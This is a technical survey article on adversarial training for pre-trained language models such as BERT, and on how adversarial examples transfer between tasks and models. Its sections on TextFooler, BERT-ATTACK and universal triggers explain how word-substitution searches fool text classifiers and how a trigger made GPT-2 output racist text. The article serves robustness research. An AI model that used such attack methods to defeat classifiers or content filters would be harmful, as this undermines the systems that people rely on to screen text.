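# Limits of adversarial training for language models that are pre-trained first and fine-tuned later

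## Pre-training, fine-tuning and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model withstand small input changes chosen to make it fail. Researchers developed it mostly on image classifiers, which are trained for a fixed task from the start, using images paired with their correct labels. Language models are instead trained first on a very large body of unlabelled text. In this stage, called pre-training, the model learns to predict hidden or upcoming tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers then adapt the resulting base model to a downstream task, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on data for that task.

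The usual form of adversarial training requires a task with correct answers, but for most of a language model's training, nobody has chosen that task yet. How much this limits the method depends on details of both procedures, which one small classifier can illustrate.

### One classifier, two stages

Suppose we want a program that labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The standard method of the late 2010s comes from the paper *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the model of the same name.

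BERT's pre-training uses 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the token positions at random. It replaces the token with a blank marker at 80% of these positions and with a random token at 10%, and leaves the rest unchanged. For each chosen position, the model uses the text on both sides to assign a probability to every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000. The loss is low when the original token gets a high probability. BERT is also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. GPT models have a simpler task, which is to predict each token from the ones to its left. Neither method needs human labels, because the correct answers come from the text itself.

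The network has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the text into vectors, which are called the text's representation. In the smaller BERT model, the encoder has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, and it gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. The head is the small final part that turns those vectors into an answer. During pre-training, that answer is a set of probabilities over the vocabulary.

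For the review classifier, the developer keeps the encoder and replaces the head with a new table of weights. The table has one row of 768 numbers for each of the two labels, or 1,536 in all. Its only input is the encoder's vector for a special marker at the start of every text. Training on labelled reviews then adjusts both the 110 million old parameters and the 1,536 new ones. This takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues say their results can be replicated from the pre-trained model in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, Google's AI accelerator.

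Developers fine-tune a separate copy of the pre-trained model for each downstream task, so changes to the copy for sentiment analysis do not affect the copies for other tasks.

Larger models are still pre-trained on unlabelled text, but they rely less on fine-tuning. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes prompting as the main way to apply them to tasks. The model writes out its answer without a task-specific head, and when the prompt contains worked examples (in-context learning), it can take on a new task without changing its weights.

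### A synonym that flips the answer

An adversarial example is an input changed within set limits so that the model errs although the right answer has not changed. With text, the obvious limit is meaning. Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give this line from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Change "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's verdict flips from negative to positive. No reader would take the new sentence for praise. (The victim in this case was an LSTM, an older type of network, but BERT fell to the same method.)

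TextFooler attacks a model using only the confidence scores it returns for input text, without access to its internals. It first ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and measuring how much the score changes. Starting with the most important word, it gathers near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and drops any that push a sentence-similarity score below a threshold. If one of the remaining candidates flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

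This attack reduced the accuracy of BERT fine-tuned on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8% (a table in the revised paper has 97.0% and 6.6%). It changed about 13% of the words and used an average of 743 queries per review, for reviews averaging 152 words. The result is from 2019 and concerns a small model, so it is not an estimate of how current systems would do.

Some of those flips may not have been errors, because the similarity score is only a proxy for whether the right answer stayed the same. Jin and colleagues asked people to check this on two other datasets. Human labels for the original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% of the time on sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. If the lower figure held for Yelp, and 15% of the successful attacks had changed the right answer, BERT's accuracy would still be only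 about 20%.

The attack's success depends more on which words are replaced than on the use of synonyms. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words in the film reviews, BERT still got 68.3% right. When they replaced the same number of words but chose them by importance, it got 11.5% right. A model can be quite stable under ordinary variation in wording and still fail badly when someone searches for the worst variation.

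### The min-max objective

The simplest remedy is to collect adversarial examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. When Jin and colleagues did this with BERT, accuracy under attack rose only modestly, from 11.5% to 18.7% on the film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on the sentence pairs. One likely reason is that the added examples were made to fool the original model, while the later attack generated new ones against the retrained model.

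Adversarial training proper makes its examples anew at every step, against the model as it stands at that moment. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form. For $n$ training examples it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

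In the inner problem, the attacker takes an input $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$ and finds the change $\delta_i$, from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, that makes the loss $L$ largest. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this worst loss, averaged over all $n$ examples, as small as possible.

Adversarial training adds a set of allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$, to the input, correct answer and loss used in ordinary supervised training. This set defines what the model is supposed to be robust against. A model with a low worst-case loss is robust to every change in $\mathcal{S}$, but has no guarantee of robustness to changes outside it. For the review classifier, the ideal $\mathcal{S}$ would contain every rewording that leaves a negative review negative.

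Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Normal training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to lower the loss, but here the parameters stay fixed while the input changes to raise it. Each step changes every component of the input by $\alpha$, in the direction given by the sign of that component's gradient. If the result is outside the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest allowed point. After a few steps, the trainer updates the model on the altered input with its original label.

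Mądry and colleagues had reason to think that gradient search was a good enough attacker, at least for images. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses were very close together, with no outliers. There could still be rare, much worse points that gradient search fails to find. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The method therefore gave only partial protection, even with a known task and clean labels.

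### Embeddings in place of words

Gradient steps require an input that can change by small amounts, such as the brightness of a pixel. Words cannot change this way, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "contrived" to "engineered".

One alternative is to search over real word substitutions, as TextFooler does, but this takes many queries. The Yelp training set has 560,000 reviews, so at 743 queries each, one pass through it would take about 416 million queries. In the continuous case, even strong adversarial training schemes use fewer than ten gradient steps per training step, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Word substitution also has a problem that more compute would not solve. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *FreeLB* that it is unclear how to build word swaps that reliably preserve the label without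 people checking them, since a word's meaning depends on its context.

The other way is to leave the words unchanged and perturb their embeddings, the vectors that the network first looks up for the input tokens. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) did this with an LSTM pre-trained as a language model. Zhu and colleagues later used it to fine-tune BERT-type models. If $X$ is the sequence of token vectors, the model receives $X+\delta$, and the allowed set is a ball containing every $\delta$ whose overall size is at most some small $\epsilon$. Projected gradient steps now work as they do on images. They still require a lot of computation, because $K$ steps take $K$ forward and backward passes through the network where normal training takes one. Zhu and colleagues offset part of this extra computation by collecting parameter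 gradients during the same passes.

When embeddings are perturbed instead of words, $\mathcal{S}$ no longer represents rewordings that keep the meaning. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged that a perturbed vector corresponds to no word and that an outside attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they proposed the method only as a regulariser to improve a classifier's performance on ordinary text. It reduced the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%.

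Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary strictly stronger than a text-based one because it can make changes that no text could. This is only partly convincing, because a small ball around "contrived" contains many points that no sentence reaches but may contain no other word, not even "engineered". A model that is robust inside the ball may still be vulnerable to synonyms. Their main results are also scores on clean text, such as a rise from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Papers in this field that report improvements from adversarial training may not have tested the trained model against attacks.

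### The claim, in three parts

A common view is that adversarial training belongs to fine-tuning and has little to do with pre-training. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) described the practice of the time in roughly those terms in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*. This view combines three claims that could be true or false separately.

**Task-specific adversarial examples do little for the pre-trained model.** TextFooler's word swaps exploit a classifier's boundary between positive and negative, and the base model has no such boundary until someone adds a classification head and trains it. In Miyato and colleagues' ordinarily trained classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because language-model pre-training had placed the two words close together for fitting the same sentences. Adversarial training on sentiment labels moved "bad" down to nineteenth.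 This is useful for sentiment, but there is no obvious reason why it should help with a task such as finding the names of proteins. However, all the fine-tuned copies start from one encoder, so a weakness there could surface in any of them. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) points to attacks on pre-trained encoders that need no knowledge of the downstream task.

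**Pre-training offers no natural adversarial objective.** It provides an input and a loss, but the correct answer is doubtful because several words may fit a gap equally well. It is even harder to say which changes to a passage should leave the prediction unchanged. Virtual adversarial training avoids part of this problem because it penalises changes in the model's own prediction and so needs no labels.

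The method therefore suits only some uses, probably those with a settled task, labelled data, access to the weights and enough computing power. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls retraining computationally infeasible for large language models and notes that defences for closed models have to rely on queries alone. Pre-training is thus only part of the reason for the method's limited use, since computing demands and lack of access could rule it out for most people even if pre-training had a perfect adversarial objective.

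The stronger of the claim's two versions is that nobody can use adversarial training in pre-training at all. Liu and colleagues provided a counterexample in 2020, when they pre-trained BERT with an adversarial term in the loss.

The weak version is that adversarial examples for one task, such as reviews collected for a sentiment classifier, do not automatically make the base model more robust. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because they perturbed the embeddings of the pre-training text and did not reuse examples from any task. A test would involve training an encoder on the adversarial reviews, fitting a new head for an unrelated task, and running a fresh attack on the result. It would then compare the model's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still answers correctly under that attack, with that of an encoder that never saw the reviews. One pair of tasks would not be enough,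 since sentiment and topic may have more in common than sentiment and grammar. For image encoders, *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) still listed the transfer of robustness across downstream tasks as a major open question.

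## Why pre-training has no clear adversarial objective

Adversarial training as a defence requires someone to decide which mistakes the model should stop making, and unlabelled text does not determine that. The min-max objective itself carries over to pre-training unchanged. Liu and colleagues write both stages as one formula, in which a model maps an input to one of a set of possible answers, which are the task's labels in fine-tuning and the vocabulary in pre-training. In *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, Wang, Gong and Liu (2019) trained language models with a version of this objective, applying small worst-case perturbations to the vectors that the model uses to score its output words and keeping the corpus word as the right answer. They aimed to reduce overfitting, and for that purpose it matters little whether a perturbation resembles anything an attacker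 could do.

### What becomes of each ingredient

Adversarial training needs an input, a correct answer, a loss and a set of allowed changes. Even the input is more complicated in pre-training than in the review classifier, because in a GPT-type model each token is the answer to one prediction and part of the input to all the later ones. An attacker who changes "contrived" to "engineered" in a training text therefore changes both the correct answer at that position and the input to later predictions. Perturbing embeddings avoids this, because the training program can shift the vectors that the model reads and still score its predictions against the original tokens.

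Defining the correct answer is a bigger problem, because pre-training has no task label, only the token that the writer happened to use, and other words would often have fitted. *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) measures this variation using 55 English passages for which about 40 people had guessed the next word at each point. It splits the guesses into two groups and compares them by total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no word in common. The average distance was 0.443. Some of that is noise, since each group had only about 20 guesses per context, but people clearly do not agree on a single right word.

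Ordinary pre-training works despite having the same ambiguous targets, so one could object that ambiguity should be no worse for adversarial training. The pre-training loss for a corpus word $w^*$ in context $c$ is $-\log q(w^*\mid c)$, where $q$ is the model's predicted probability. Different writers choose different words in similar contexts, so over a large corpus the model learns roughly how often each word occurs in those contexts.

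In pre-training, the attacker in the inner problem is given the word the writer used and looks for a change that makes the model less likely to predict it. If a review calls a plot "dull", the change might make the model favour "slow", and if the review says "slow", it might do the reverse. Both count as successful attacks, although the model still predicts a fitting word each time. A high loss in pre-training may therefore only mean that the model prefers a different good word, whereas in sentiment classification it means that the model leans towards the wrong verdict.

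### "Film" and "movie"

The set of allowed input changes is the hardest part of the objective to define. For a classifier, it should contain changes that keep the answer the same, but pre-training has no general definition of "the same answer."

If "film" is changed to "movie" in the sentence "I want my money back for this film", a sentiment classifier should still label it negative, and any other label is an error. But a language model predicting the next word should give different predictions after "film" and "movie". "Festival" follows "film" more often than it follows "movie", while "theater" and "star" more often follow "movie". The choice of word is also weak evidence about whether the writer is British or American, or is writing formally or casually, which should slightly shift the predictions for the rest of the review. A model trained to make the same prediction after both words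 could at best predict a blend of the two distributions. That blend would fit each distribution less well than a separate prediction, so requiring invariance would work against the ordinary pre-training loss.

The same goes for changes that look like noise. A typing error should not affect the sentiment label, but a good model of text should assign a higher probability to further typing errors after it.

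A model should be invariant to a change in its input when the change carries no information about the rest of the text. One clear case is a change in how the text is split into tokens. The word "revolution" may be one token or four ("re", "v", "ol" and "ution"). The text is the same either way, so the model should assign the same probabilities to whatever comes next, and this is clear without specifying a task. Models normally see only the standard split in training, and other splits make them less accurate. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, report that random non-standard splits reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8%.

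Steger and colleagues also tried splitting tokens at random during training as a remedy. They pre-trained a 50-million-parameter model on web text this way, then fine-tuned it with standard splits on questions about the letters inside words. It did better than a normally pre-trained model at every level of splitting, but its accuracy still fell as the test inputs were split more finely, and they call the robustness mild. Part of the gain may come from better spelling, since smaller tokens expose more of a word's letters. The gain was much larger when they also used random splits in fine-tuning. The Llama model had ordinary pre-training, and random splits in fine-tuning were enough to keep its accuracy almost constant.

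The program picks splits at random instead of searching for the worst one, so this is not adversarial training. Models trained with the random splitter from the first experiments generalised well to other random splits, but against a search for harmful splits they did significantly worse than models trained with more evenly drawn splits. So even in a case where invariance is clearly the right requirement, pre-training with it gave limited protection in the one small model tested.

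### Attacked reviews as plain text

Adding adversarial examples to the pre-training corpus does not supply an adversarial objective, because the model still learns only to predict text. For example, TextFooler altered a film review to say that the characters are "cast in impossibly engineered circumstances". When the model trains on this sentence, the loss falls as the model gives each word a higher probability after the words before it, such as "circumstances" after "impossibly engineered". The model therefore gets better at predicting the kind of text that TextFooler produces. It never has to judge whether the review is favourable, so training cannot correct that judgement.

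Words that occur in the same contexts tend to get similar vectors. Training on text that has "engineered circumstances" where critics usually write "contrived situations" could therefore still bring the two phrases closer together as a side effect. But the same tendency put "bad" close to "good" in the classifier of Miyato and colleagues, so it does not reliably teach a model which changes preserve sentiment.

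If a line such as "Verdict: negative" follows the review, the label becomes a token to predict, so the model is trained on the task answer. This is supervised training in the format of pre-training, because somebody has chosen the task and labelled the reviews. Only a token or two in each passage carries the label. The attacks would also be out of date, since TextFooler made them against an earlier model.

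In theory, one can build pre-training entirely from labelled tasks and attack the model afresh at each step. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies this case. Each of $T$ pre-training tasks asks the model to sort points into two classes. For task $t$, the model gets a set $D_t$ of labelled examples and a new point $x_t$ with label $y_t$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker may move the new point by a limited distance, and the objective is:

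$$\min_{\Theta}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le \epsilon\sqrt{d}} L\big(y_t\, f(x_t+\Delta;\,\Theta, D_t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\Theta$ its parameters and $d$ the number of coordinates of each point. This is the usual min-max objective, averaged over tasks instead of single examples, and it is well defined because every task has labels. Kumano also assumes that the attacker's limit is smaller than the length of the vector of class means, so no attack can completely cancel the signal separating the two classes. No similar assumption is available for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a passage.

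Under these assumptions, adversarial pre-training can bring the model arbitrarily close to the lowest possible robust error on new tasks of the same family, given enough pre-training tasks and clean examples. Standard pre-training cannot. The proof covers only simplified transformers and points drawn from Gaussian distributions, so it is not evidence about language models. It does show that pre-training can have a clear adversarial objective even when nobody has chosen the model's final task. The difficulty of defining one for language models comes from using unlabelled text.

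### The model's own prediction as the label

If the correct answer is missing, the training program can use the model's current prediction in its place. This is virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* for data with few or no labels. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

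The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. In the second, $p(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's predicted distribution over possible answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The attacker looks for the small perturbation $\delta$ that changes the prediction most, and the trainer then reduces that change. The weight $\alpha$ controls how much the second term counts. The hat on $\hat\theta$ marks a copy of the parameters that stays fixed during the update, so training pulls the perturbed prediction towards the clean one.

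The second term does not contain the label $y$, so it can be computed on any text. A longer account, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), uses "virtual" to mean that the model provides a stand-in label.

To find the worst $\delta$, the program starts from a tiny random vector, computes the divergence's gradient $g$ there, and uses $\delta=\epsilon\,g/\|g\|$. The random start is needed because the two predictions are identical at $\delta=0$, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives the attacker no direction to move in. One such step is usually enough, and the whole method takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

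An example shows how this differs from the ordinary adversarial loss. Suppose three words fit a gap, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A perturbation changes these to 0.52, 0.25 and 0.23. In the corpus, the second word fills the gap.

The ordinary adversarial loss looks only at the corpus word after the perturbation:

$$-\ln 0.25\approx 1.39$$

The virtual adversarial term compares the two distributions:

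$$0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.52}+0.30\ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.25}+0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.23}\approx 0.007$$

The attack added only 0.18 of the 1.39. The loss on the clean input was already $-\ln 0.30\approx 1.20$, because the model gave 70% of its probability to the other two words. The loss would reach zero only if the model became certain of the corpus word, which would be wrong in a context where three words fit. The 0.007, by contrast, comes entirely from the shift.

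The two losses also differ greatly in how strongly they push the model. A network gives every word a raw score before it outputs probabilities, and the table shows how strongly each loss pushes that score up or down at the perturbed input.

| Fitting word | Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | Push from the ordinary adversarial loss | Push from the virtual adversarial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
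| First | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| Second (in the corpus) | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

Training on the ordinary adversarial loss strongly raises the probability of the corpus word relative to both alternatives, while the virtual term moves all three probabilities slightly back towards their values before the perturbation. If the writer had used the first word instead, the same perturbation would have lowered the ordinary loss from 0.69 to 0.65, but the virtual term would still have been 0.007. This is why Liu and colleagues chose the virtual term when they pre-trained BERT.

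The stand-in label is only as accurate as the model. Miyato and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should be close to the truth when there is plenty of labelled data. For next words, it is fairly rough. In Groot and colleagues' test, the distance between GPT-2's predictions and the human guesses was 0.607, compared with 0.443 between the two groups of people. Ilia and Aziz found in *Predict the Next Word* (2024) that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT all reproduced human variation poorly. Still, a rough distribution is probably a better description of which words fit than a single word is.

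A second weakness is that the virtual term doesn't measure correctness. A model that ignored its input and always made the same prediction would score zero, the best possible value. The ordinary loss has to prevent this, and it may not be strong enough. When Miyato and colleagues applied the method to IMDB film reviews in 2016, it reduced the error rate to 5.91%, slightly lower than with ordinary adversarial training. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets with few labels, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suspected that the virtual term on unlabelled text had outweighed the loss on labelled text, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

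### From small shifts to whole words

Smoothness can thus be defined without a task, so adversarial training and pre-training can be combined despite their mismatch. The definition need not involve word predictions either. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), which deals with pre-trained transformers in general, uses attacks on the features a model computes to avoid assuming any downstream task.

The effect of a smoothness penalty depends on the size of the allowed set. A language model loses no information by ignoring a tiny shift in an embedding, but an attacker who can only type words cannot make one. Enlarging the set to include other words would make the penalty more relevant to real attacks but bring back the conflict over "film" and "movie". *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) searches for the largest divergence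 among real word substitutions, but during fine-tuning, where a task determines what should stay the same. In pre-training, the same penalty would reduce the model's sensitivity to the writer's choice of words.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, give some idea of what strict smoothness costs. A model $f$ has a Lipschitz bound of $K$ if

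$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le K\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for all inputs, which means that its output can never change more than $K$ times as much as its input. Unlike virtual adversarial training, this covers large changes as well as small ones. They kept the bound in force throughout pre-training by limiting the size of the weight matrices. With a bound below 10, a model of 145 million parameters predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for a normally trained one. To match the normal model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which guarantees nothing.

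The conflict is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The bound combines the worst cases for each part of the network, and the real model may be far less sensitive. On one large batch of text, the largest internal value in the model with the astronomical bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the normal model. It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from the nature of text and how much from the training method. The only test of resistance to attack was on a small image classifier, where a tighter bound did help, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the language models would withstand word substitutions.

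In theory, training on embedding changes can protect against changes to the input itself. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves an upper limit on the error of a simplified transformer under attack, and this limit falls as the perturbations used in training get larger. The model solves regression problems with known answers, so the result does not remove the difficulty with unlabelled text. Its inputs are also continuous, so a small change to an input becomes a small change to its embedding, whereas a real attacker has to replace one word with another.

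The survey *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists virtual adversarial training as a regulariser that usually needs less computation than adversarial training but may protect less against targeted attacks. The main new methods from 2025 and 2026 for making next-token pre-training more robust are random token splits and Lipschitz bounds, and neither searches for worst-case inputs. No work from these two years appears to apply such a search to pre-training on plain text at the scale of current models.

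## When adversarial examples transfer between tasks and models

Unlabelled text gives adversarial training no clear target, so developers might try using one from a specific task. They could attack a fine-tuned sentiment classifier, collect the reviews that fool it, and use them to make the base model more robust. This makes most sense if the base model already has the weaknesses those reviews exploit. One sign of that would be transfer, where an adversarial example made against one model or task also fools another.

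Adversarial examples can transfer in three ways. In same-task transfer, an example that fools one model also fools another model for the same task. For instance, a review altered to fool an LSTM sentiment classifier may also fool a BERT one. In cross-task transfer, the altered review also causes errors in a model for another task, such as topic classification, or in the pre-trained base model. In inheritance, an attacker uses only the base model to craft an example, which later fools models that other people have fine-tuned from that base model.

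Borrowing adversarial examples for the base model relies on transfer between tasks, but most of the evidence from text is about transfer within the same task. The evidence on inheritance comes mostly from images.

### What it means to fool a base model

A base model does not classify sentiment, so to say that an altered review fools it, we need some other meaning of "fool".

If a successful attack on a pre-trained language model meant changing the words it predicts, many good predictions would count as failures. A different prediction after a different word is often correct, as with "film" and "movie".

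Attacking a pre-trained model that has no task yet could also mean triggering output that people would object to in any context. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short token sequences that have the same effect whatever text they accompany. One such trigger made GPT-2 produce racist text even when the rest of the prompt had nothing to do with race. This search doesn't require a labelled dataset, but Wallace and colleagues had to decide which output to search for, which is closer to choosing a task than to having none.

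A more general approach is to look at the encoder's vectors. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, study attacks on image encoders that have no classification head. For an encoder $g$, they write the attacker's aim as

$$g(x+\delta)\neq g(x),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

Taken literally, this is far too easy, because almost any change to an image changes its vector a little. The real aim is to change the answer of a downstream classifier $f$ that the attacker has never seen:

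$$f(g(x+\delta))\neq f(g(x))$$

To measure the success rate of an attack on an encoder, researchers therefore have to build classifiers for some tasks on top of the encoder and count how often the attack makes them misclassify inputs.

### Two tasks on one encoder

Suppose an encoder turns a review into two numbers, (0.8, 0.5). Task A is to decide whether the review is favourable, and its head uses only the sign of the first number. Task B is to decide whether the review is about a film, and its head uses only the sign of the second. Both numbers are positive, so both answers are yes.

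An attacker who wants to fool task A looks for a rewording that makes the first number negative. Suppose the new text has the vector (−0.2, 0.45). This flips A's answer but not B's, because the search didn't reward changing the second number and it hardly changed.

An attacker who targets the representation as a whole might instead reach (−0.1, −0.1), which flips both answers. This attack moves the vector only slightly farther than the other, 1.08 compared with 1.00, but in a direction that affects both heads.

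Fooling both tasks at once still takes a larger change than fooling either one. The vector is 0.8 away from A's boundary, 0.5 from B's and 0.94 from the corner where the two boundaries meet. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.9 could flip either answer, but not both with one change.

A long move can also fail to change either answer. If the attacker moved the vector 1.08 in the opposite direction, to (1.7, 1.1), both answers would be harder to change than before. Zhou and colleagues describe this problem in real encoders, where a large perturbation may only move an image within its own class.

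How far an attack on A affects B depends on how similar the two heads are. A linear head multiplies the vector by a set of weights and uses the sign of the result. If the attacker moves the vector a distance $c$ directly against A's weights, B's answer flips when

$$c\cos\theta > m_B$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two heads' weight vectors, and $m_B$ is the distance from the original vector to B's boundary. In the example, $\theta$ is 90° and its cosine is zero, so no attack of this kind flips B, whatever its strength. With $c=1.0$ and $m_B=0.5$, B would flip at any angle below 60°. The angle between two sentiment classifiers trained on different reviews could easily be that small.

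Attacks may transfer between unrelated tasks more often than a simple geometric estimate suggests. If heads pointed in random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions, the cosine between two of them would typically be about 0.04, which would make transfer unlikely. But real heads are not random, and real attackers change words and cannot adjust one coordinate at a time, so an attack on sentiment will usually also disturb other parts of the vector.

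So far the encoder has stayed fixed, but fine-tuning normally changes it, which moves the boundaries relative to the attacked vector. If A's boundary moved from 0 to −0.15, the vector (−0.1, −0.1) would be on the correct side again. In a plot of image features, Zhou and colleagues saw that some attacked images had left their class in the pre-trained encoder, but the fine-tuned model classified them correctly. An attacker who knows only the base model therefore has to push the vector well past where the boundary is likely to be. If fine-tuning left the encoder unchanged, a limit on how far any attack can move the representation would protect every head whose boundary is farther away than that limit.

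### Same task, different model

The early experiments on text kept the task fixed and changed the model. Jin and colleagues took the altered texts that one classifier got wrong and gave them to two other classifiers for the same task. The other classifiers still got between 74.9% and 90.2% of the IMDB film reviews right, but only 49.4% to 67.7% of the sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset.

The attack did not cause all of these errors, because the classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered text. BERT classified 90.9% of the original reviews correctly and 90.2% of the reviews altered to fool a convolutional network, so that attack barely transferred. Compared with accuracy on the original texts, accuracy fell by roughly 1 to 14 points for reviews and 22 to 35 points for sentence pairs. The comparison is only rough, since the texts on which an attack succeeds are not a random sample.

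Jin and colleagues also write that examples made against BERT, their most accurate model, transfer best, but their results don't really support this. They tested each of the four older networks on examples made against BERT and on examples made against the other older network for the same task. The BERT examples did more damage to only one of the four.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports the same difference between tasks with another attack. The attack runs the sentence through a pre-trained BERT and takes the words with the highest predicted probability at the position to be changed. It then chooses among them by querying the fine-tuned model under attack, so its success doesn't show that the fine-tuned model inherited a weakness from the base model. When the altered texts were given to other models, accuracy was 71% to 87% on IMDB and 43% to 60% on MNLI, another collection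 of sentence pairs.

Adversarial examples may transfer more on sentence pairs partly because some alterations change the right answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid in a red hat who is running, from which "A kid is running" follows. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl", the sentence no longer follows, and every good model should change its answer. When Li and colleagues had people label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each dataset, the labelers' accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB but from 90% to 70% on MNLI.

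Some of these results could be explained by edits that changed the correct answer. ESIM, an older network, lost about 17 points on MNLI examples made against BERT, which is less than people lost. When examples were transferred between the smaller and larger versions of BERT, however, the loss was 40 points or more. Changed answers probably can't account for all of that, so the two versions seem to share real weaknesses.

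Text length could matter too. The attacked SNLI sentences average 8 words, and the IMDB reviews average 215. If an attack changes the most informative word in a long review, a second model may still have plenty of other evidence, but in an eight-word sentence it has little.

### Pre-trained models as targets

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers, varying one design choice at a time. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 test texts, picked 500 successful attacks at random, and counted how many also fooled each of the other models. The results below are for AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted into four topics, and for an attack that replaces words with dictionary synonyms. The BERT family consists of BERT and two similar pre-trained models, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

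| Examples made against | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled convolutional networks | Fooled the BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional networks | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| The BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial examples made against the BERT family fooled the older networks about twice as often as examples made against the older networks fooled the BERT family. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT-type models spread their attention over more of the words, so changing a few keywords affects them less. The pre-trained models were much more vulnerable to each other's examples than to those made against the older networks.

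Yuan and colleagues conclude that pre-training on large amounts of text makes models more resistant to transferred attacks, but their other results make this less certain. Transferred examples fooled networks that started from pre-trained word2vec word vectors 41.3% of the time on average, about the same as networks that started from random vectors (41.5%). The rate was much lower, 26.3%, for networks that read text character by character. How a model splits text into tokens affected transfer more than any other factor in the study. BERT-type models differ from the others in both tokenization and pre-training, so it isn't clear how much of their advantage comes from each.

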